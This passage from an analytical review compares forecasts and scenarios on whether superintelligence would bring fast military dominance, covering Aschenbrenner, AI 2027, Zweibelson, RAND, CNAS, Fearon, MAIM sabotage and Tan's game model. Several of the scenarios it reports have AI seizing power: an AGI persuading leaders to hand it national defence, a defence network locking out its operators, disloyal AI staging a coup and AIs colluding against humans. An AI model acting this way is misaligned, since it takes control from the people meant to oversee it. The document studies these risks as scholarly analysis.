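The race with China is harder to judge. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a forum post from March, used Anthropic's Claude to compare Aschenbrenner's essays with the evidence, so its grades deserve some caution. The comments below it are more useful. One commenter saw no sign of the arms race central to Aschenbrenner's argument. Another replied that Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei, which a government racing for AGI would be unlikely to do. Aschenbrenner expected an all-out effort only once China's leaders believed AGI was close, and they may not believe that yet.

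A third commenter, who keeps a scorecard, marks one of his forecasts as wrong. He had expected freely available models to fall a couple of years behind the best ones, but the commenter puts DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, three to six months behind. Others in the discussion dispute the grade because some of these models may have learned from the outputs of American ones. Even if they did, a rival's ability to keep up by copying is still a problem for a theory that depends on a lead of years.

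The clearest miss Claude found in Aschenbrenner's forecasts was economic. He had forecast AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest figure Claude found in March was $60 billion. As one reader pointed out, that was within a factor of two with months still to go, so it is weak evidence of how his forecast will look at the end of the year.

### A slower scenario in which the factories come first

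Not all of the forecasts that military planners used in 2024 were as early as Aschenbrenner's. SCSP's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), a defence paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, cites crowd forecasts that put a fuller form of AGI, including physical skills, in 2032. It also cites a survey of AI experts as giving a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. (The figure looks like a slip, since the passage it quotes has the date moving thirteen years earlier from 2060, and that would be 2047.)

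*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) shows how a later date changes the military story. Its author, who worked on *AI 2027* and posts on the forum LessWrong as romeo, wrote it in three days and calls the endings its weakest part. In the scenario, AI companies spend the late 2020s selling products, and AI doesn't fully automate their coding until January 2033. The story then splits depending on how fast AI improves.

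In the fast branch, an American company has superintelligence by the end of summer 2033 and later loses control of it. There is no war between the powers. In the slow branch, China gets superintelligence in June 2035. The US is only four months behind, but AI is improving so fast by then that the gap in capability is huge. China's leaders give the AI control of nearly a billion robots, and by late 2035 it has built an air defence system that can stop intercontinental missiles. The US has been threatening strikes, but it surrenders when it sees the system.

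Six months is a very short time to build a national missile shield, but much of the work is already done when superintelligence arrives. In early 2032 China has 200 million robots and America has 40 million. China makes another 100 million a year, about eight times the rate that *AI 2027* reaches a year after superintelligence. China has also caught up in chipmaking equipment, so it can produce AI chips faster and more cheaply than the West.

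The author expects slow AI progress to favour China because it gives Chinese industry time to catch up on computing power and build robots. Aschenbrenner also worries about China outbuilding the US, but in the race for datacentres over the next few years. In the later scenario, ordinary industrial strength decides both who gets superintelligence first and how quickly they can use it.

The last six months are still the least supported part. Under the AI's direction, the robots, drones and computing power all double every month, which would be a 64-fold increase over the six months. The author's only explanation for how the factories get materials and energy that quickly is new mining techniques and breakthroughs in physics. Some of the earlier steps now look less likely too. After talking to experts, the author now thinks there is only about a 30% chance that China masters advanced chipmaking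 as early as it does in the story.

### Zweibelson's missile shield

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson 2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a story in which the United States is ruined despite having a working missile shield. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027, partly through theft, and the US government seizes the American systems under emergency powers. By 2030, American AGI has built a defence that makes incoming hypersonic missiles and other weapons harmless.

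The AGI persuades American leaders that only it can protect the country, and on 27 May 2030 it takes full control of national defence. China's AGI concludes within 12 hours that it faces an almost certain threat. It then attacks by means other than missiles, which the shield had dealt with. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving people to live as they did in the seventeenth century.

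Zweibelson uses AGI to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant domain, which is closer to superintelligence. Zweibelson's opening date looks too early, because OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in November 2026.

He ends with a second story, set entirely in 2030. American companies demonstrate AI that outperforms all human experts in the spring, and China announces its own in June and moves against Taiwan. Drone swarms launch, infrastructure fails, and almost overnight 80% of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. Most of the other 20% don't use certain social media or have much access to computers. In July Russia, which has fallen behind, detonates four nuclear weapons in orbit and wrecks the world's satellites. The US and its allies switch on an AI defence network in October, and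 a week later it locks out its operators.

These stories illustrate what Zweibelson calls phantasmal war, in which AI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real and may win without a battle. That could be quick, since it requires neither factories nor a disarming strike. But he offers no evidence that any system could change how most of a population views its own independence within days. He also gives less weight than Aschenbrenner to a short lead. He thinks that if the US reached AGI in early 2028 with China three to six months behind, the lead might be too small to offset China's gains.

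### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | AGI or superintelligence | Decisive military effect | Interval | Main mechanism | Does the nuclear deterrent fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | AGI 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | Early 2030s | Up to about 3 years after superintelligence | Decades of weapons research done in years | Probably |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence December 2027 | None between the powers | 12 months to a million robots a month | Robot factories, then a peace deal | No |
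| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Superintelligence April 2028 | Coup in China around 2030 | About 2 years | Disloyal Chinese AI | No, the coup bypasses it |
| romeo, slow branch | Superintelligence June 2035 | Late 2035 | Up to 6 months | A billion robots and a missile shield | Yes, America's |
| romeo, fast branch | Superintelligence summer 2033 | None between the powers | None | Company loses control of its AI | Doesn't arise |
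| Zweibelson, first story | AGI late 2026 | Shield in 2030, mutual ruin in May 2030 | About 3½ years | Missile shield, then AI against AI | China's missiles are useless, but China can still retaliate |
| Zweibelson, second story | AGI spring 2030 | Taiwan, from June 2030 | About 3 months | Mass persuasion, cyber attack and drones | No |

Of these writers, only Aschenbrenner argues at any length for the interval between superintelligence and military dominance. His argument rests on the speed of research, and he asserts without support that production and training will keep up. Kokotajlo and Lifland base their one-year estimate for building the robots on wartime factory conversion, but they don't date a decisive advantage. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* extrapolates trends to estimate China's robots and chips, then guesses at the final six months. Zweibelson gives no argument for either of his intervals.

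The similar dates in the early 2030s shouldn't count as independent estimates, because Zweibelson relies on Aschenbrenner for the comparison with thermonuclear weapons, the danger of theft and the value of a one- or two-year lead. His two stories vividly describe how a war could unfold, but they aren't further evidence for the 2030 date.

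## What defence and security analysts say against fast military dominance

The analysts who doubt fast military dominance aren't all responding to the same people. Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), published on the national security site Lawfare two months after *Situational Awareness*, responds to Aschenbrenner by name. But it disputes his forecast of AI progress and hardly discusses weapons.

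Others write about AGI and military power in general. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon cites Aschenbrenner in a footnote as one of many people who compare AI's likely effects with those of nuclear weapons. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Shashank Joshi, defence editor of the Economist, respond to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American research organisations, also discuss AGI in general. Not all defence writers share these doubts. Zweibelson expects "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought.

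A general argument about armies can give good reasons to think a date is too early, but it won't show whether *AI 2027* should have allowed three years for the factories instead of one.

### Objections that need AI to be slow

Kannegieter accused Aschenbrenner of four leaps of faith: that GPT-4 is about as smart as a bright high-school student, that models can reason, that training data won't run short, and that researchers will eliminate hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). Kannegieter thought models matched patterns in their training data without learning the underlying rules. His evidence was that GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of sums right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that don't use language, the best model scored 43% in July 2024, while people averaged 84%.

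The ARC evidence is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is a bigger problem for Kannegieter, because the forecast only requires models to speed up research, whether or not they truly reason.

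His point about reliability has held up better. He warned that an AI researcher would soon be useless if it made up even a few of its results and then built on them. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those failures don't necessarily involve invented results, but they do mean someone still has to check the agents' work.

Kannegieter claims only that solving these problems will take new tools and more time. His objection could therefore push back the expected date of military dominance, but it doesn't remove the reason to expect it. If superintelligence arrived in 2037, everything Aschenbrenner says about sensors and drones could still come true in the early 2040s. Kannegieter thinks ten more years would allow a lot of progress on AI safety and on trust between governments. He also thinks leaders who believe the next three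 years will settle who runs the world could justify almost anything, and he compares this to the domino theory, which helped take the US into Vietnam.

### More like electricity than a bomb

On ChinaTalk, Horowitz questions the assumption that AGI will arrive at a single moment and immediately solve problems that nobody could solve before. He also questions the assumption that a technical breakthrough is the same as a government putting it to use. Both assumptions would remain doubtful even if AI kept improving quickly. When the host asks which test result would convince him that AI is the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon, he says this is the wrong way to think about it.

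Horowitz regards AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* follows him in comparing AI to electricity, which made other things work better but wasn't itself a weapon. Such a technology increases military power directly, through new equipment, and indirectly, by making a country richer.

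This fits Horowitz's older work on how military innovations spread, known as adoption-capacity theory. Adopting an innovation requires money and changes in training, careers and doctrine. A rich country can find the money, but the organisational changes are often harder, especially for successful armed forces whose senior officers built their careers on the old methods. The inventor may therefore gain less than a rival that reorganises faster. For example, Britain's navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies were ahead in learning to fight with them.

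Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a related argument that technological revolutions have changed the balance of power mainly through the slow spread of general-purpose technologies across whole economies. He thinks countries with a broad supply of engineers and technicians who could apply the new technology did best, even when others had made the most advanced inventions. On this view, the size of a country's lead in AI models is a poor guide to how much power it will gain. General-purpose technologies also take decades to spread, so the early 2030s would look very early for superhuman AI to decide wars.

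The two theories suggest that the first country to develop AGI could be slower than a rival to gain military power from it, a possibility the scenarios mostly leave out. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will be slow to use them, while China will make them later but adopt them faster. RAND likewise treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as separate.

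Joshi gives the example of Ukraine, where an average pilot of a small attack drone hits the target about 15–20% of the time and an elite one 70–75%. Software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal, raises the rate above 80%. A soldier can learn to use it in about half an hour. With it, an average crew would need a quarter as many drones for the same number of hits.

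This example is evidence against the view that armies always adopt technology slowly. The software works with a drone that soldiers already have and shortens their training. A new aircraft is much harder to adopt. Joshi says the Royal Air Force doesn't expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz suspects that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve, but they may be right about how long they take to design and introduce an aircraft. Military effects could therefore arrive years apart, starting with software upgrades to existing weapons.

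Dumbacher (2025) makes a similar distinction in *The Path of Most Resistance*. She classes AGI as information technology, which has a military effect only when someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. That is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory result will immediately become a weapon. The argument applies less well to cyber attacks, because the rival has already built the hardware and connected much of it to networks. Dumbacher accepts that AGI could produce a strategic surprise, and she expects its strongest effects to come through information, such as a fake that misleads a president's staff.

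### The CNAS test: useful and affordable

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) avoids the argument about AI timelines by assuming that AGI exists or soon will. CNAS thinks that even then, neither the US nor China would automatically become dominant. The country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do that, the AI would need to perform specific, valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. CNAS thinks this conversion will sometimes be unworkable.

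The cost condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI designs an undersea drone that can follow a missile submarine, but the rival can make a convincing decoy for a tenth of the price. The drone works, but the side buying it will run out of money first. A superintelligence might make the drone cheaper, but a rival with its own superintelligence might make the decoy cheaper too.

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

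- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and hear
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- the political effects that follow.

Only the third is directly about weapons, and the fourth could harm the country that builds AGI first. The first is probably the most important in a long competition, but new factories and higher growth take time to supply an army.

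CNAS still wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. These proposals are slightly at odds with the claim that AGI doesn't bring automatic dominance, but they make sense if CNAS considers dominance possible and wants to prepare before it's too late. Whether such intervention would work is also disputed, and some strategists expect rivals to sabotage each other's projects long before anyone wins.

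### RAND's wonder weapon

RAND's best-known list of AGI's dangers is also agnostic about military dominance. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. He had drawn up the five problems with his RAND colleague Joel Predd:

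1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" for whoever gets it first.
2. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale.
3. It might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act as an independent power on the world stage.
5. The race to build it might cause instability, and even war.

Aschenbrenner's shortest route to victory falls under the first problem. Mitre's example is a highly effective cyber attack, which he calls a "splendid first cyber strike" after the strategists' term for a disarming nuclear strike. The second problem takes longer because it requires widespread adoption. Mitre says each of these might happen but gives no probabilities or dates. He asks the government to look for possible wonder weapons, let military staff experiment with AI, and plan for the possibility that China pulls ahead.

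*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, proposes preparing to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it first, by making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. This strategy makes sense if a country can survive being second. If the first wonder weapon disarmed everyone else within weeks, there would be little time to use the defences.

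### What greater intelligence can't do in a war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what AGI could do for an army, and treats better decisions and faster decisions separately. He says he can't judge whether AGI is close.

An enemy can reduce the advantage of better decisions by being unpredictable. A superintelligence playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who rolls a die to pick each move would win about a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw the rest. Fearon makes the same point about a general who tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack. War has more room for skill than rock-paper-scissors, but many famous victories were also gambles. Germany beat France in 1940 with a surprise attack through the Ardennes, but the Allies could have cut the attackers off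 if they had noticed in time. Weisiger thinks AGI might find the best gamble available, but it could still fail.

This is a strong argument against expecting AI to win through brilliant generalship. Agent-5 wins every war game in *AI 2027*, but that would help less in a real war than it sounds. The scenarios rely more on new weapons than on better generals, though, and coin tosses won't help an army whose enemy can see every vehicle and hit all of them at once.

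Weisiger argues that new weapons and superhuman speed wouldn't be enough for fast dominance, though he admits that fast drone swarms and near-perfect surveillance might overcome the advantages a prepared defender has today. But Ukraine and Russia have countered each other's drones with jammers and simple nets, and whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. Equipment doesn't last long under that much fire, so an army using AGI would need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit how much the AI could achieve.

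If factories can produce the million robots a month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, much of Weisiger's supply limit disappears. If they can't, the AI has few machines to command. Weisiger also assumes that opponents will develop countermeasures in time, which would be harder if AI sped up weapons research as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

Weisiger does think that AGI would widen the gap between the best armed forces and poorly prepared ones, and that cyber attack is the area where it would most plausibly far outperform people. But he doubts it could leave an enemy defenceless even there, because governments already isolate some critical systems from outside networks. A battlefield victory also might not achieve its political purpose. The US had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

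### Nuclear weapons and the limits of an untested plan

Fearon makes the most direct argument against a decisive military advantage. He expects AGI to be useful in war, but he doesn't think it would let a country take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power. He defines AGI broadly enough to include superintelligence, and says his argument doesn't depend much on when AGI arrives.

He uses North Korea to show how little ordinary strength counts against a nuclear state. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A side whose army has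 been beaten can still raise that risk, so a country with a much bigger economy or better drones doesn't necessarily win.

Fearon argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of things to go right at once, and that nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that every step worked would be only 37%. An attacker would build in backups, and superintelligence could simulate the attack many times. But the simulation would rest on guesses about hidden weapons and enemy decisions, and a leader who trusted it would be risking retaliation against the country's cities.

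Fearon is less persuasive when he relies on what he can't imagine. He says he would be surprised if there weren't clever ways to protect nuclear communications, but a superintelligence might find ways around them. He anticipates this reply and compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If one side may give AI any ability that physics permits, he argues, then no defence is good enough and no useful discussion of policy is possible. This is a fair complaint, and it puts the burden on people like Aschenbrenner to describe how a particular attack would work and how long it would take to build, but it doesn't show that the defences will hold.

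Fearon concedes in his chapter that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory in a smaller war, and he mentions Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If one side could find every intrusion in its own networks while shutting down the other's command systems, its conventional forces might gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic. These would be important victories, and some could come well before anyone could defeat a great power.

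Even if Fearon is right about the nuclear balance, leaders may not share his view. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps et al., points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AGI. Fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike is impossible.

### Could a superintelligence reorganise the army itself?

People who expect fast dominance can reply that the historical evidence on military adoption comes from human organisations. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* wouldn't need twenty years to retrain a generation of officers if it could do their jobs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also describes a route by which a large AI lead produces an economic and industrial advantage first, and a military one only "eventually". Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead of months avoids much of the adoption problem, since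 a small team could use a cyberweapon without reorganising an army.

The strength of this reply depends on what causes the delay. Some of it is thinking and paperwork, such as design, planning, contracts and training manuals, which a superintelligence could presumably do very quickly. Some is physical work that has to wait for machines and materials. The rest is waiting for people to agree. Horowitz recalls on ChinaTalk that moving 0.05% of the defence budget into a drone programme called Replicator took more than 40 briefings to Congress. Congress would still have to approve the money even if AI could write those briefings in minutes.

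Fearon thinks no amount of intelligence can fully remove this last kind of delay. He cites Arrow's theorem, a proof that no voting method can always combine people's rankings of several options into a group ranking while meeting modest conditions of fairness and consistency. This seems a weak point here, because the Manhattan Project moved quickly even though the theorem applied then too, and a government in a hurry can give orders without a perfectly fair way to combine everyone's preferences. He makes a better practical point, that thousands of people have conflicting interests and know things they don't tell the planners.

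Urgency can shorten some of these delays without any superintelligence. Joshi describes how Ukraine scrapped many of its peacetime rules to make drones, including some about where to put explosives factories. So long delays aren't inevitable, but Ukraine was already being invaded. In peacetime, leaders would have to be convinced of the danger before their government moved that fast.

Some evidence could help show which view is right before superintelligence arrives. The most useful would be how long armed forces with access to the best AI take to get from a working prototype to a trained unit that can fight with it. If that interval keeps shrinking as the models improve, the scenarios look more plausible. If design time falls from a year to a week but the whole process takes nearly as long as before, the sceptics are right about where the bottleneck is. It would also help to know whether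 commanders who trust an AI's plan still wait for the same approvals.

AI companies offer an early hint of how adoption may go, since few organisations are keener to use AI. Anthropic staff think AI has sped up their own work far more than METR found the company's progress had sped up. Staff may be overestimating their gains, but the gap may also arise partly because faster work has to wait for experiments, computing power and decisions that haven't sped up as much, as adoption theory would predict.

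These objections don't settle what would happen with a much more capable AI, because superintelligence might overcome obstacles that today's models can't. A frightened government might also stop requiring human approval, as both governments increasingly do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

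## The view that rivals would act before one side could win

Some writers accept that superintelligence could overturn the military balance but still don't expect the leading country to win. They think a rival might sabotage the leader's AI project before it was finished, the race might ruin the leader, or other countries' defences might improve along with the leader's weapons.

### Sabotage before the finish

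In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to disable the leading country's superintelligence project while it still can, because the project threatens the rival's survival whether or not the leading country keeps control of it. The rival would be at the leading country's mercy if that country kept control, and may be destroyed along with everyone else if it didn't. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

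The rival's spies would probably first find out what the project was doing, and then insiders or hackers would quietly spoil its training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the rival could openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think the leader could escape by putting its datacentres underground. Digging would take years, the rival could interfere during construction, and a bunker wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

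Ideally, each government knows that a bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, so none makes one and nobody attacks. But even modest sabotage could matter in a close race. If China slowed an American project by 25% to 40%, as happens to DeepCent in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the last 12 months of work would take 16 to 20 months (12 ÷ 0.75 to 12 ÷ 0.6). A 40% slowdown would erase a six-month lead.

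Critics of MAIM doubt that a rival would know when to attack. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, discusses in *Refining MAIM* (2025) an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to bomb datacentres that violate an international moratorium. His proposal assumes that outsiders can spot dangerous progress in time to stop it, and MAIM relies on much the same assumption. A satellite can photograph a huge datacentre, but the picture won't show whether the AI inside is two years or two months from superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

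Even a country that could spy perfectly on its rival wouldn't know which level of AI should trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas each new AI model may look only a little more threatening than the last. The country also has to act before the disaster it fears, while a nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate.

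Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think the right measures could turn the urge to sabotage into stable deterrence. They are probably right about motives, but a government can be determined to stop a project and still fail to act in time. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance which projects they would attack. That would help by making the red line clearer, but governments would still have to detect when a rival crossed it.

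Sabotage could also turn into war. Hendrycks and colleagues want datacentres built far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, and they think hacking will probably make bombing unnecessary. But a government that has just lost its most important project might still retaliate. Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, cites their argument as an example of the hype about military AI and deterrence.

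Still, a rival could try sabotage without being sure it will work. Even CNAS, despite its doubts, wants Washington to rehearse an intervention against a Chinese project. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the most dangerous period is the last year or two before superintelligence, when a rival is frightened and can still intervene.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what else would follow if it were true that superintelligence would win wars. They take this assumption from people who want America to race, including Aschenbrenner, rather than defending it themselves.

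They think AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It has to increase military power extremely quickly or in a single jump, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, or see where it was heading and interfere. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence. The argument for racing also depends on governments knowing about superintelligence, understanding these military effects, and putting their own survival first.

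A rival that understands the stakes has a strong reason to attack the leader's project, and must do so before superintelligence exists, because a decisive advantage would mean the rival could no longer deter the leader. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might try a limited attack using hackers, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the US wouldn't start a full nuclear war in response. They note that Amodei has publicly called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

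They see only three ways for a country to race without running a significant risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is. But the case for racing assumes that they do.
- It keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible for something so large.
- Its rivals think they can win the race themselves, in which case the race is close and the leader could lose.

The last of these seems the most realistic. If China were three months behind, it might prefer to keep building rather than bomb anyone, but then the US lead would be only three months.

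A country that avoids war still has to control the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control is most likely during the sudden jump in AI capability needed for a decisive advantage, and a race leaves less time to prevent it. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people enormous power within the winning country, which might end liberal democracy there.

They conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back and each races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A treaty that both sides could verify would therefore solve much of the problem.

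### Would governments really start a preventive war?

Rendall and his co-authors accept much of this. The three risks they identify are that the US might be overtaken, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of AI. But they give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack first. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence, and many will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyber attacks might not stop the research. Bombing datacentres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.

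Those doubts apply best to the years before AI progress accelerates dramatically. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's best AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a source of conflict between the US and China.

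If leaders take superintelligence seriously only at the last minute, they could have very little time to act. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. A rival that took six months to find out about the coder and understand what it meant would have three months left to negotiate, sabotage the project or go to war. Most arms control talks between the US and China would take longer than that, and the short deadline might push a frightened government straight to war.

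Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the US can reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and can then either frighten Beijing into accepting American rules or overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They call this "a tall order". Much of *Situational Awareness* is about how powerful the US could be after the intelligence explosion, so a war during the explosion would badly disrupt Aschenbrenner's schedule.

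They don't think China is visibly racing to superintelligence yet, and say the story of an all-out race comes largely from American companies and officials. That may make an attack in the near term less likely. But this could change quickly, since China might feel it had to join in if it believed the US was racing.

### The suicide region

Katzke and Futerman hope that the danger of a race will persuade governments to avoid one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a game theory model to argue that the size of the danger won't slow anyone down once a race is under way.

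In the model, two countries decide whether to deploy AGI. (He uses the term for systems that can improve themselves and surpass people, so it covers what this section has called superintelligence.) Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, and is then worth *V*. If it isn't safe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value when things go well, so the payoffs are:

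- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a country does better by leading or following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the suicide region. Inside it, a rational country deploys AGI even though its expected payoff is negative.

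Suppose that the investment costs $1 trillion, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing:

| Cost of catastrophe to each country | Countries rush to deploy above | Deployment has a positive expected payoff above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $12 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $2 trillion | $102 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion | $1,002 trillion |

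If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and AGI is worth $50 trillion, the leader expects to lose $26 trillion and the follower expects to lose $50 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow.

The pressure to deploy first grows if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Each would then rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing, because going first seems to reduce the chance of disaster. Many people in AI companies reason this way about their competitors.

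The threshold in the table is low because Tan assumes that the leader dominates absolutely, leaving the follower a share of about zero. Tan supports this mainly by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the follower kept 40%, the threshold for rushing would rise from $2 trillion to $10 trillion, and if it kept half, neither country would want to pay to go first. So a race can still happen when the follower keeps some share, but it is most intense when the follower gets nothing.

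The more important assumption is that the follower can only wait or deploy. It can't sabotage the leader, and its nuclear weapons don't protect it after the leader deploys. When Tan applies the same approach to a nuclear first strike, a country that waits survives, so its payoff is zero, and the size of the disaster deters the attacker again. With the numbers above, a first strike against a $100 trillion threat of retaliation becomes worthwhile only at $102 trillion.

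If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the follower keeps its independence and the pressure to rush is much weaker. Tan's model assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It does show how dangerous believing the claim could be, because governments that believe it may deploy AI earlier and with less safety research, perhaps before they have any new weapons.

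Tan contrasts this with a RAND model in which countries can agree to restrain themselves if the expected harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Both could be correct, since RAND's model describes the choice before a race starts and Tan's describes the end of one. If so, governments are more likely to reach an agreement now than once they think superintelligence is a few months away.

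### What if everyone else's defences improve too?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's own forecast that cures for cancer and ageing will be available by 2029.

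Buterin starts with the biological attack that concludes the race ending. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it about 18-fold, enough to stop a disease in which each patient would otherwise infect 15 others. Sensors that detect unknown viruses could also make it hard to infect the world unnoticed. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit lamps and filters in buildings.

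He also expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the long run, because software developers could use superhuman AI to find bugs in their code before releasing it. People could have their own slightly weaker AI to warn them when a stronger one was manipulating them. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

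Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. He doesn't see the contradiction. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so AIs descended from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's models invent nearly all the new technology. Those AIs work together against humans, which leaves no trustworthy second-best AI to install the filters or advise the politicians.

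He also separates surviving an attack from winning a war. He agrees that good defences could prevent a knockout blow. But to win, France, for example, would have to defeat an enormous robot army built by the American and Chinese economies, as well as protect its power grid from hackers.

This is a good answer for his story, in which the two strongest AIs have joined forces. It is much weaker for a contest between the US and China, where the second-strongest AI belongs to the other side and has strong reason to build defences. In *AI 2027*, neither country clearly wins the arms race. Kokotajlo's point about France also implies that, however early superintelligence arrives, this kind of victory can't happen until the factories are built.

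Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI and wants international regulation, but he thinks attack generally beats defence where AI is concerned. Another forum user, shanzson, writes in the follow-up scenario *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* that Kokotajlo also accepts that a later superintelligence would leave more time for defensive technology.

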